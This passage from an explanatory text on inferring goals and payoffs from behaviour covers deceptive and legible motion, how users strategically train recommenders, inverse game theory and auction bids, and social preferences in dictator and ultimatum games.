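The radius is 2 for goal 1 and 0 for goal 3, so the walker can keep goal 3 hidden until arrival. However, the radius depends on the observer. This one judges only by the walker's current position, whereas a more suspicious observer might treat a strange route as evidence.

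A deceptive route also stops working if the observer learns from earlier trips. If a cash truck always sets off towards the wrong bank, its first turn soon becomes a reliable clue to the right one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 consecutive trips on grids with five possible goals. The observer was a neural network that predicted the goal from roughly the first half of each trip and was then updated using the true goal.

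Existing deceptive methods hid the traveller's goal well at first, but less well as the observer learned. Changing the route after each trip didn't solve this, because the traveller was always responding to what the observer had already learned. The researchers' own method also anticipates what the observer will learn from the next trip. It hid the true goal better throughout, though its routes were slightly longer. In a harder test, simulated pirates chased the traveller towards the goal they thought most likely. With every method, the pirates caught travellers more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest with the new method.

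### Actions chosen to be understood

People often want an observer to know what they are doing. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement from legible movement in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*. A movement is predictable if it is what an observer would expect from someone with a known goal. It is legible if it lets an observer work out an unknown goal quickly. When two mugs stand side by side, reaching straight for the right-hand one is predictable, but it looks almost the same as reaching for the other. Swinging the hand out to the right first is less predictable, but it shows the observer sooner which mug the person wants.

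Their legibility score averages the probability that the observer gives to the true goal $g^*$, with more weight on early steps:

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\sum_t (T-t)\,P(g^*\mid\text{steps up to }t)}{\sum_t (T-t)}$$

$T$ is the total number of steps. The three routes to goal 1 in the table score 0.89, 0.41 and 0.15. The first two are equally short, so on this grid a walker can make goal 1 clear without taking a longer route. But no detour would distinguish goal 3 from goal 2.

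To test the distinction, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed 432 people videos of a dot, a two-armed robot or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects (*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*). Viewers guessed the goal better from the legible movement than from the predictable one, scoring 6.75 against 5.73 on a measure that combined speed and accuracy, where random guessing would score 2.5. The effect was small, with the type of movement explaining about 2% of the variation in scores.

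Viewers found the direct reach more expected for the dot and the human, but not for the robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought the robot would move, each described a different path. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would have to go round the other object. Legibility depends on what the observer expects, and people don't have settled expectations of an unfamiliar robot.

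Exaggeration also has a limit. In Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), viewers became less confident about the robot's goal when its movement strayed too far from what they expected. The formula doesn't predict this because it assumes the robot is pursuing one of the listed goals, whereas viewers can conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else.

An observer who knows that someone is trying to be clear can infer more from the same steps. After a walker steps left, the observer in the table is 79% sure of goal 1. If the observer knew that the walker would step left only for goal 1, it could be certain. It could even recognise goal 3 before the walker arrives. Suppose the walker has gone right and up to D4, then turns right. That step fits goals 2 and 3 equally well, but a walker trying to make goal 2 clear would have kept going up, past the row that contains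 goal 3, so the turn suggests goal 3.

The same reasoning applies to demonstrations meant to teach, as in the paperclip assistance game, where the woman made one of each to show that she valued both. It is valid only when the person means to communicate. In experiments on learning new words, *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* found that people stopped drawing the extra conclusion when a speaker's gestures were not part of a deliberate attempt to communicate.

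### Inverse inverse planning

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a general method for animation. Inverse inverse planning selects actions that lead a viewer who uses inverse planning to a particular conclusion.

In their main example, a robot and a small, weak piece of cheese move around a kitchen. The robot can push the cheese towards the tile it wants or away from it, or ignore it. To show a helpful robot, the program searches for the animation $\sigma$ that maximises:

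$$\sum_t P(\text{robot is helping}\mid\sigma_{1:t})$$

An animation does better on this sum if the robot's helpfulness is obvious from the beginning. A robot that wants to help and simply acts efficiently often doesn't show its helpfulness, because the cheese may not need help.

The researchers asked 98 people what the robot was doing in a set of animations. The percentages show how many gave the intended answer.

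| Intended impression | Robot acts efficiently | Animation planned for the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 6% | 73% |
| Hindering | 29% | 62% |
| Indifferent | 75% | 73% |

The comparison exaggerates the effect of the robot's actions. The program could also choose where the characters started and whether the cheese's attempts to move succeeded, so some of the improvement came from those choices.

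The method is equally good at misleading people. In another test, a hopping lamp moved as if it were struggling with a light box. Of 35 viewers, 96% thought the box was heavier than another light one, and 69% thought it was heavier than a box that weighed five times as much. This kind of performance can fool an observer that relies on ordinary inverse planning, because the performer can run the same calculation in advance.

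### People who train their recommender

Recommendation systems are probably the observers that people try to influence most often. A recommender treats a click as a sign that someone likes a video, but the person may also be considering how the click will affect later recommendations. Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to someone now, but they expect that clicking on it will make each of their next 20 recommendations worth 0.1 less. They should skip the video, and the recommender will wrongly infer that they don't like it.

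In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave this way. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. The songs were random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers told them. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the general public's taste. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the system would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information.

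Participants who thought that likes and dislikes mattered most rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds.

Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues argue that this can't be the main explanation, because behaviour also changed in ways the instructions never mentioned. For example, people who heard about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who heard nothing. But if people were trying to improve their own recommendations, information about the system should have mattered more to those who expected to receive recommendations, and the researchers found no clear sign that it did. They suggest this is because people brought habits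 from services such as Spotify.

In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things in everyday life. Some ignored songs they liked so they wouldn't be recommended too many similar ones, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. Correcting for this on a real platform would be hard, because a click made for pleasure looks the same as one made to train the system.

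Some people also act with other users in mind. In a survey of 100 people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow and share certain accounts to stop the platform from suppressing marginalised groups. An observer who read these actions as personal taste would misjudge both the users' motives and their preferences.

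People also change their behaviour when they think they are teaching an AI how to act. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Across five experiments, people who believed their decisions would train an AI were more willing to give up money to get a fair split. According to WashU Arts & Sciences, where the researchers work, participants continued to do this even after learning that the training had stopped.

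### When the observer does not know which it is

An observer often can't tell whether someone is helping it, hiding from it or ignoring it. It can treat the person's attitude, $z$, as another unknown and calculate a probability for each combination of attitude and goal:

$$P(g,z\mid a)\propto P(a\mid g,z)\,P(g)\,P(z)$$

Chandra and colleagues did something similar for their simulated viewers, who considered whether the robot was helping the cheese, hindering it or indifferent to it. The viewers also allowed for the possibility that a character was acting at random, so they didn't have to treat odd movements as evidence of a hidden purpose.

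Even a few people hiding their goals can make the evidence much weaker. Suppose a quarter of walkers are hiding their goals on the grid where the step up from the start is blocked. The rest, whether helping or indifferent, step left for goal 1 and right for goals 2 and 3. Since most walkers aren't hiding their goals, the observer's best policy is to guess goal 1 after a step left and goal 2 or 3 after a step right. But this gives everyone who is hiding a reason to step the wrong way, since a detour carries a penalty of only 2 and guarantees that the observer will guess wrong.

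| Observer's conclusion | If nobody hides | If a quarter hide |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of goal 1 after a step left | 100% | 60% |
| Probability of goal 1 after a step right | 0% | 14% |
| Share of guesses that are correct | 67% | 50% |

The observer never catches anyone who is hiding their goal, but if it tried to, it would lose more correct guesses about honest walkers than it would gain about people who hide. If it doesn't know how many people hide, it can report a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

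Later steps can provide better evidence. A walker who went left but wants goal 2 has to turn back, which someone taking a shortest route would never do. Near a goal, deception may become impossible or no longer worthwhile. A useless movement can also reveal a wish to communicate. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* (Royka, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that people tend to see a movement as a message when it is repetitive and unlikely to achieve anything else, as a wave is.

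If the observer eventually learns people's true goals, it can check whether their earlier detours clarified or obscured those goals, and so estimate how many people were helping it and how many were hiding their goals. It could also compare how people behave when they think it is learning from them and when they think it isn't. The ultimatum experiments suggest a problem with this comparison, because people who have been teaching an AI may keep acting as teachers after the lesson ends.

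## Recovering players' payoffs from how they play a game

The guard in the previous section knew what the thief stood to gain and lose. An observer often has to infer such payoffs from how the players act. This is harder than inferring the reward of someone acting alone, because a player's choice also depends on what the player expects the others to do.

Suppose Ann and Bob go hunting, and each chooses separately between stag and hares. A stag is worth 3 to each of them, and hares are worth 1. If they choose different animals, they get nothing, because neither can catch anything alone.

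If Ann thinks Bob will hunt stag with probability $p$, hunting stag is worth $3p$ to her and hunting hares is worth $1-p$, so she should hunt stag if $p$ is above 1/4. An observer who sees her hunting hares can't tell whether she likes hares better or would rather have stag but doubts that Bob will join her.

### Regret and inverse game theory

The usual solution is to assume that players' expectations of one another are correct. The observer can then use regret, which is how much more a player could have gained by acting differently while everyone else did the same:

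$$\text{regret}_i=\max_{a'}\,u_i(a',a_{-i})-u_i(a_i,a_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff, $a_i$ is what the player did, and $a_{-i}$ is what the others did. If Ann hunts hares while Bob hunts stag, her regret is 3. In an equilibrium, nobody has any regret. For example, if both hunt hares, neither has any regret because, although both would have preferred a stag, neither could have caught one by switching alone.

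In inverse game theory, an observer looks for payoffs that would make the observed play an equilibrium. Many sets of payoffs usually fit. Suppose the observer sees Ann and Bob both hunting stag. The table shows three sets of payoffs that Ann might have. In each case, Bob's payoffs are the same as hers.

| | Both hunt stag | They choose differently | Both hunt hares | If Bob switched to hares, Ann would |
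|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hunt hares |
| Stag always better | 2 | 0 | −1 | Hunt stag |
| All zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | Do either |

The second row comes from Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that seeing both players hunt stag shows only that, for each player, hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hares when the other player hunts stag. The payoffs when the other player hunts hares could be anything. An observer who picked the wrong row would predict Ann's behaviour correctly only as long as Bob kept hunting stag.

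### Using several games

Watching the same people in several games can rule out some of these payoffs. Suppose a woman and her colleague drive to the same office. The bridge takes 10 minutes if one of them uses it and 20 if both do. The ring road always takes 15 minutes and has a £2 toll.

On Monday, she pays the £2 toll to take the ring road, and her colleague takes the bridge. Switching to the bridge would have added 5 minutes to her trip, so saving £2 is worth at most 5 minutes to her. On Tuesday, roadworks raise the ring road time to 19 minutes, and both of them take the bridge. She could have saved a minute by paying the toll, so saving £2 is worth at least 1 minute to her. She therefore values a pound at between 0.5 and 2.5 minutes.

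The range is this narrow because the observer already knows most of her payoffs, including how long each route takes. The observer also has to know how the drivers affect each other. An observer who thought the bridge always took 10 minutes would conclude on Monday that she likes the ring road, or even that she likes paying tolls.

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, showed that this difference also affects how hard the payoffs are to compute. When the observer knows the structure of the game, each possible deviation gives one linear inequality, as in the example. A computer can solve these inequalities in polynomial time, meaning the work grows manageably with the size of the game. This holds for most games that researchers study, including those with too many combinations of actions to list. When the observer must also work out which players affect one another, the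 problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Finding payoffs that explain an equilibrium can be easier than finding an equilibrium from the payoffs, which is hard even with two players if they choose independently. However, payoffs that are all zero always satisfy the inequalities that define an equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude them by requiring each player's payoffs to add up to 1. This also fixes the payoffs' scale, but it doesn't always exclude payoffs that are the same for every outcome.

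### Predicting play without choosing one set of payoffs

An observer who only wants to predict what players will do may not need to choose between the payoffs that fit. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, describe each outcome by features such as travel time and distance, with unknown weights $w$. Let $\sigma$ be the observed probabilities of the outcomes, and let $R(\sigma,w)$ be the most that any player could gain on average by changing their behaviour, for example by taking the ring road whenever they would have taken the bridge. The predicted probabilities $\hat\sigma$ solve:

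$$\max_{\hat\sigma}H(\hat\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R(\hat\sigma,w)\le R(\sigma,w)\ \text{for every }w$$

The observer doesn't know the weights, so the predicted play must give no more regret than the observed play for every possible choice of weights. Many predictions meet this condition, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy $H$, as maximum-entropy IRL does for one person. The observed play doesn't have to be an equilibrium, so the method allows for players who make mistakes.

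Waugh and colleagues prove that this prediction has the smallest worst-case error, on a standard measure, of all the predictions that meet the condition. The method can also predict play in a new game with the same features, such as the same road network with one road closed. This requires assuming that people who did well by their own preferences in the old game will also do so in the new one.

### Working out values from bids

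Auctions are a useful case because a bidder's payoff has a simple form. In a first-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Someone who bids exactly what the item is worth to them gains nothing by winning. Bidding less increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely.

Let $v$ be the bidder's value, $b$ the bid and $n$ the number of bidders. $G(b)$ is the proportion of all bids that are below $b$, and $g(b)$ is the density of bids at $b$, which measures how common bids of about that size are. The bidder beats all $n-1$ rivals with probability $G(b)^{n-1}$, so the expected profit is $(v-b)\,G(b)^{n-1}$. At the best bid, the benefit of a slightly better chance of winning exactly balances the extra payment:

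$$(v-b)(n-1)\,g(b)=G(b)\quad\text{so}\quad v=b+\frac{G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}$$

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of values without assuming its shape.

Suppose bids are spread evenly between 0 and 50. Then $G(b)=b/50$ and $g(b)=1/50$, so $G(b)/g(b)=b$. A bid of 30 implies a value of 30 + 30 = 60 if there are two bidders, and 30 + 15 = 45 if there are three. The implied value is lower with three bidders because bidders with more rivals bid closer to their true values.

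The formula assumes that bidders have correct expectations and care only about their average profit. The table shows how the value behind the same bid changes if they don't.

| Situation | Value implied by a bid of 30 |
|---|---|
| Two bidders | 60 |
| Three bidders | 45 |
| Two bidders, but this one thinks the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 50 | 40 |
| Two bidders, but this one dislikes risk (utility is the square root of profit) | 45 |

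The formula also assumes that bidders know their own values and that these values are independent. These assumptions may be reasonable for people buying a chair to sit on, but companies bidding for an oil field are all estimating the same unknown amount of oil. The winning company has probably estimated too high, a problem called the winner's curse, so sensible companies bid more cautiously.

Caltech's *Lecture notes* explain that bids from auctions with a fixed number of bidders can't show whether the item is worth the same to every bidder or whether bidders have separate but correlated values, for example because a painter is in fashion. Comparing auctions with different numbers of bidders can help, since the winner's curse is usually worse with more rivals.

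### When players are still learning

Companies that advertise on search engines take part in a new auction for every search, and their rivals keep changing. They may never reach an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that an advertiser learns well enough to do nearly as well, over many auctions, as with the best single bid. For every fixed bid $b'$:

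$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(b_t;v)\ \ge\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T u(b';v)-\varepsilon$$

Let $T$ be the number of auctions, $b_t$ the advertiser's bid in auction $t$, and $u$ the advertiser's profit against the bids that rivals actually made. The observer looks for every value $v$ for which the advertiser's regret per auction is at most the allowed amount, $\varepsilon$.

For example, suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for £50 in a week. A higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for £90, and a lower one 60 clicks for £20. If the advertiser has no regret, the 50 extra clicks were worth at most £40, so a click is worth at most 80p. The 40 clicks the lower bid would have lost were worth at least £30, so a click is worth at least 75p. If the observer allows a total regret of £5 for the week, the range widens to between 62.5p and 90p.

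Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to auctions run by Microsoft and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated value. For some of each advertiser's listings, the bids were close to the best possible. For most of the rest, regret was well above zero, which may mean that the advertiser was still learning. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the estimates were right, because Microsoft didn't know what a click was worth to each advertiser.

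Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could check estimates of players' values because they had assigned the values themselves. They put 120 people into groups of five for a simulated advertising auction that ran once a second for 25 minutes. Each person received a random value per click between 21 and 45 coins and could change their bid at any time.

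The bids never stabilized. People changed them more often as time went on, even in a version of the auction where the best strategy is always to bid one's true value. Even so, the regret-based method estimated values at least as accurately as methods that assume an equilibrium.

All the methods worked reasonably well for people with high values and badly for those with low values. In the second half of the session, people with the highest value earned within 6% of what the best fixed bid would have brought them, while those with the lowest value fell short by more than 50%. Since the values were random, differences in education or personality are unlikely to explain this gap. Nisan and Noti suggest that people with low values found losing frustrating and kept bidding too much to win. An observer who assumed people cared only about money could mistake this wish to win for a high value per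 click.

One response is to treat low regret as likely rather than certain, as *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) does. Another is to assume even less about how people learn. In *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (2022), Maddux, Pagan and colleagues assume only that each new action is at least about as good as the player's previous one, given what the others last did. Their method finds all the payoffs that best fit this assumption, and they tried it on Coca-Cola's and Pepsi's advertising budgets.

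### What multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning can guarantee

Multi-agent IRL extends these ideas to games where the players' actions also change the situation they face next. Many of its guarantees rely on players making occasional mistakes. If players follow the softmax rule and know how likely the others are to take each action, their play is a quantal response equilibrium, and the frequencies of their actions carry information about the size of the payoffs.

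Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with the same payoffs as in the hunting game. Suppose β is 0.5 for Ann and 1 for Bob. Ann then hunts stag 78% of the time and Bob 89%. Let $x$ be the advantage of stag over hares when the other player hunts stag, and $y$ the advantage of hares over stag when the other player hunts hares. If these are the same for both players, the softmax rule gives:

$$0.89x-0.11y=\frac{1}{0.5}\log\frac{0.78}{0.22}\approx 2.53$$

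$$0.78x-0.22y=\log\frac{0.89}{0.11}\approx 2.09$$

The solution, approximately $x=3$ and $y=1$, is correct and rules out the two wrong rows of the earlier table. But to find it, the observer had to know both values of β and that the players had the same payoffs. If Ann and Bob had also shared the same β and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical, and one equation can't determine two unknowns.

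The answer is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If the observer recorded Ann hunting stag 77% of the time instead of 78%, the estimate of $y$ would fall from 1 to 0. Ann and Bob rarely hunt hares, so their play contains little information about their payoffs when they do.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for a unique answer in zero-sum games. If the players have $m$ and $n$ possible actions, the frequencies provide $m+n-2$ equations, so rock, paper, scissors has 4 equations for 9 unknown payoffs. The answer is unique only if the observer can describe the payoffs with few enough weights and enough of the equations are independent to determine those weights. Otherwise, the paper's method estimates the whole set of weights that fit. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) shows that an observer can sometimes estimate β as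 well, provided the overall scale of the payoffs is fixed in advance.

For games with more general payoffs, Freihaut and Ramponi offer a weaker guarantee. With enough data, play based on the recovered payoffs is close to an equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player could gain much by deviating, but the payoffs themselves may still be wrong. The amount of data their proof requires grows with the number of combinations of actions, and ten players with three actions each have 59,049 combinations. In the version for two players who follow the softmax rule, halving the probability of the rarest action multiplies the data required by 16. Both results assume that the observer can collect data on any situation and any combination of actions, which is rarely possible with people.

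In *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) sped up the search for payoffs by splitting it between two competing calculations. One adjusts the payoffs to make the observed play as stable as possible, and the other finds the most profitable deviations from that play. They prove that this method finds suitable payoffs in polynomial time for a wide range of games, including many that unfold over time. On data from Spanish electricity markets, it predicted prices better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting technique, though accurate predictions don't prove that the payoffs are right.

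### Paying players to reveal their payoffs

An observer who can change the game may learn much more. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer who can send players signals and pay them for particular actions can learn every player's payoffs as precisely as desired. This holds for any learning method the players use, as long as their regret shrinks over time.

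In the hunting game, the observer could pay Bob enough to ensure he hunts stag, then offer Ann a gradually increasing payment for hunting hares. She would switch when the payment passed 3, which would reveal $x$. The observer could then pay Bob to hunt hares and offer Ann money for hunting stag. She would switch when the payment passed 1, which would reveal $y$. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) uses payments this way to keep the other players' actions nearly constant while measuring one player's payoffs.

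These payments still don't reveal everything about what Ann wants. Suppose she would gain an extra 5 whenever Bob hunts stag, whatever she does herself. Her choices between stag and hares would stay the same, because they don't affect that part of her payoff. To detect this gain, the observer would need to see a different kind of choice, such as whether she would pay Bob to hunt stag.

### How far ahead players reason

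Even when everyone wants the same thing, people may act differently because they reason to different depths. In a well-known game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Someone who expects the others to guess at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. Someone who expects the others to think of this guesses 22, and one more step gives 15. After $k$ steps, the guess is:

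$$50\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^k$$

The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Players who guess 33 and 22 both want the prize, and differ only in what they expect the others to do. But an observer who assumed that players were in equilibrium would have to attribute a guess of 33 to some other motive, such as a fondness for the number.

When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game in experiments published in 1995, first guesses clustered around 33 and 22, and few were near 0. Guesses fell when the same group played again. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a model in which each player thinks the others are a mixture of people who reason less deeply. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted behaviour in many games. In their model, a two-step player expects some people to guess at random and others to guess 33. With an average of 1.5 steps,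 that player guesses 27 instead of 22.

Someone who reasons only a few steps ahead in a game may be able to reason further. In a 2012 study by Marina Agranov and colleagues, students adjusted their guesses to how sophisticated they thought the other players were. Someone who could work out the equilibrium might still guess 33 because they expect everyone else to guess at random.

To infer payoffs, an observer can treat the players' depth of reasoning as another unknown, much as the observer at the garden door treated the woman's belief about the lock. *MA-UITD* (2026) takes a related approach to multi-agent IRL, looking for rewards under which each player's actions were more likely than the alternatives, given what that player expected the others to do.

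Different combinations of reasoning depth and payoffs can explain the same play, just as different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same action. An observer might try to separate depth from payoffs by measuring someone's depth in a game with known payoffs, such as the guessing game, and then using it to interpret their play elsewhere. However, when Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested in 2015 whether depth carries over between games, they found no correlation between people's estimated depth in two families of games.

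## Telling motives apart in choices that affect others

If only one player acts, an observer doesn't have to guess how deeply the players reason. In a dictator game, one of two people decides how many points or how much money each gets, and the other has no say. The decision depends more directly on the chooser's social preferences, the weights they put on others' payoffs and on inequality alongside their own payoff. But a single choice usually fits several sets of weights.

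### Two choices by the same person

Suppose Ann can either take 5 points and give Bob 1, or give them both 4. She chooses 4 each, which lowers her own total by 1, raises Bob's by 3 and removes a gap of 4. She may care about Bob's points, or she may dislike inequality. She could also be selfish and have made a mistake.

Let $x$ be Ann's points and $y$ Bob's. The observer considers three utility functions:

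$$\text{altruist: } x+0.5y\qquad\text{inequality-averse: } x-0.5\,|x-y|\qquad\text{selfish: } x$$

The three start with equal priors, and choices follow the softmax rule with a temperature of 1. Ann then gets a second choice, between (4,6) and (4,4), and takes (4,6).

| Motive | P(first choice) | Posterior after first choice | P(second choice) | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
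| Inequality-averse | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Selfish | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The first choice counts against selfishness but hardly distinguishes the other two motives, because both favour (4,4). The second choice does distinguish them, because it helps Bob but makes the payoffs unequal. If Ann had kept (4,4) instead, the probability that she is inequality-averse would have risen to 64%.

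Seeing her repeat the first choice would have been much less useful. The probability of selfishness would have fallen to 7%, but the probabilities of altruism and inequality aversion would still have been 39% and 54%.

Many experiments cannot separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. In the usual dictator game, the chooser divides a fixed sum, so every point given away also narrows the gap until the shares are equal. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2026) point out this problem in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, so they let all four numbers in the choice vary independently from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible games.

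### How people infer a stranger's motives

Before using those games, Stanley and colleagues tested how people learn about someone else's social preferences. In their first experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters make choices and predicted what each would choose next. One valued both players' points equally, one valued only its own, one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and one wanted less for itself.

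This experiment used only eight different choices, and the characters often made the same one. For example, three of the four would take 4 extra points even if the other player lost 2, so participants had to combine several observations to tell the characters apart.

The researchers' Utility Bayesian Model describes an observer who assigns a probability to every combination of two weights, one for the character's own points and one for the other player's. After each choice, the observer updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule. The table compares this model with others by how badly each predicted the participants' answers, so lower scores are better.

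| Observer | Error score |
|---|---|
| Utility Bayesian Model | 5,811 |
| Best model with a few fixed types of person | about 8,470 |
| Never learns from the choices | 10,684 |
| Considers only the latest choice | 12,058 |
| Guesses at random | 13,272 |
| Two types: good and evil | 14,640 |
| Three types: altruistic, selfish and competitive | 16,905 |
| Knows the four characters and how common each is | 17,381 |

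The last three models did worse than random guessing, but the researchers fixed these models' priors in advance instead of fitting them to the participants, so the comparison is unfair. The second row, a better test, shows the best of more than 15,000 models with three to six types, all with fitted priors. This model still did much worse than the Utility Bayesian Model.

Participants made predictions as though motives varied by degree, even though the characters came in four types. The experiment covered only two weights and gave people unlimited time, and the researchers accept that people may fall back on types when they have less information.

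### What the choices revealed

In the second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting, in groups of four to eight. The computer drew their payoffs at random from all 625 games, and they had eight seconds for each response. The researchers compared 526 utility functions, which they made by switching 17 features on and off, such as whether being ahead and being behind have separate weights. They scored each function by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The winner gives option $A$, when the alternative is $B$, a utility of:

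$$\begin{aligned}U(A)={}&w_{\text{own}}(x_A-x_B)^{c_1}+w_{\text{other}}(y_A-y_B)^{c_2}\\&-w_{\text{behind}}\max(y_A-x_A,0)^{c_3}-w_{\text{ahead}}\max(x_A-y_A,0)^{c_3}\end{aligned}$$

The exponents $c$ allow for the size of a difference. When an exponent is above 1, doubling the difference more than doubles its effect.

The best-known formulas in the field ranked between 255th and 454th. The one Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, which includes a person's own payoff and separate penalties for being behind and ahead but no altruism, came 292nd. It achieved 33% of the improvement over guessing that was possible using the best formula for each participant, while the winner achieved 95%. Removing altruism from the winning formula worsened its BIC by about 442 points, and a difference of 10 is usually considered decisive.

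The table shows the average weights and exponents behind people's choices, and those that best describe what they expected of others at the start.

| | Choices | Expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Own points | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Other's points | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Exponent for own points | 0.83 | 1.08 |
| Exponent for other's points | 1.34 | 0.85 |
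| Exponent for gaps | 1.38 | 0.94 |

Participants correctly expected self-interest to be the strongest motive. They also expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the choices showed that people minded being ahead more, both overall and in 68% of individual choosers. Most earlier studies found that people mind being behind more, as participants expected. Stanley and colleagues suggest that some of those studies used too few kinds of choice, or formulas that left out altruism.

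They also propose that a dislike of being ahead is really conditional altruism, a willingness to help others catch up but not overtake. If so, there is still some doubt about what to call the motive, even with 625 games.

The paper reports that people valued their own points about nine times as much as a stranger's. This figure is the average of 30 participants' ratios, after the researchers excluded people with negative weights. A few people with almost no concern for others can greatly inflate such an average. On average, the same 30 people gave their own points 75.5% of the combined weight, a ratio of about three to one.

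A third of choosers had a negative weight on the other person's points, which the researchers interpret as spite. Estimation error may have made some near-zero weights appear negative. Others in this group may have been acting strategically, since participants knew they could meet the same person again. Across all 73 choosers, the average weight was only about 1.5 standard errors above zero, though simulations suggested that the method slightly underestimates it.

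The formula that fit best overall did not fit everyone equally well. A second formula, which measures payoffs from a midpoint of 3, described 37 of the 73 participants better.

### Changing what else could have happened

Dictator games, in which the other person can't reject the offer, leave out motives that depend on what that person does. In the ultimatum game, a rejected offer leaves both players with nothing, so a proposer who offers half may want to be fair or may only fear rejection. If the same proposer gives much less in a dictator game, fear of rejection probably explains the difference.

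A responder's motives can be ambiguous too. Someone who rejects an offer of 2 points out of 10 may dislike the unequal result or want to punish the proposer. EconPort's *Mini-Ultimatum Game Experiment*, a teaching module, adds two dictator games to test whether the responder would still choose nothing for both players over the unequal split when nobody has made an offer. Someone who only dislikes inequality would still choose nothing for both, while someone who only wants to punish would take the 2 points.

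Researchers can also keep an offer the same and change what else the proposer could have offered. In a mini-ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between two fixed offers, one of which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2. The responder can accept that split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. These results don't depend on the proposer's other option, so if responders cared only about the results, that option would not affect how often they reject the offer.

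*On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that it makes a difference. *There's Something about a Fair Split* (Radke, Güroğlu and de Bruijn, 2012) later found the following rates.

| Proposer's other option | 8:2 offers rejected |
|---|---|
| An equal split | 47.3% |
| A split that favours the responder | 39.3% |
| No alternative | 22.3% |
| A split even worse for the responder | 18.6% |

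The softmax rule gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Let $w$ be the responder's dislike of being behind, and let $k$ be an extra penalty for accepting an offer that seems unkind. Accepting is worth $2-6w-k$ and rejecting is worth 0, so with a temperature of 1:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reject})}{P(\text{accept})}=6w+k-2$$

The left side rises by 1.1 between the equal-split and no-alternative conditions. Since $w$ is the same in both, $k$ must have risen by 1.1 points, which is more than half of what the responder would gain by accepting. No estimate of how much people dislike inequality could account for this rise.

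In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) explain such results by assuming that people reward kind acts and punish unkind ones, and that they judge kindness by the intention as well as the result. Keeping 8 points is less unkind if the only alternative was to keep even more.

Intention may not explain the whole effect. The rates in the table combine offers chosen by a person with offers chosen by a computer, which has no unkind intentions. Overall, responders rejected 33.2% of unfair offers when a person chose and 30.5% when a computer did, although the difference depended on the alternative offer. Responders may also resent an offer because they can see they might have had more.

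It is less clear how far a worse alternative excuses an unfair offer. *Fairness overrides reputation* compares two earlier studies in which the proposer could have kept all 10 points. It reports that 9% of responders rejected the 8:2 offer in the study by Falk and colleagues, while almost 28% did in Matthias Sutter's.

### Reputation

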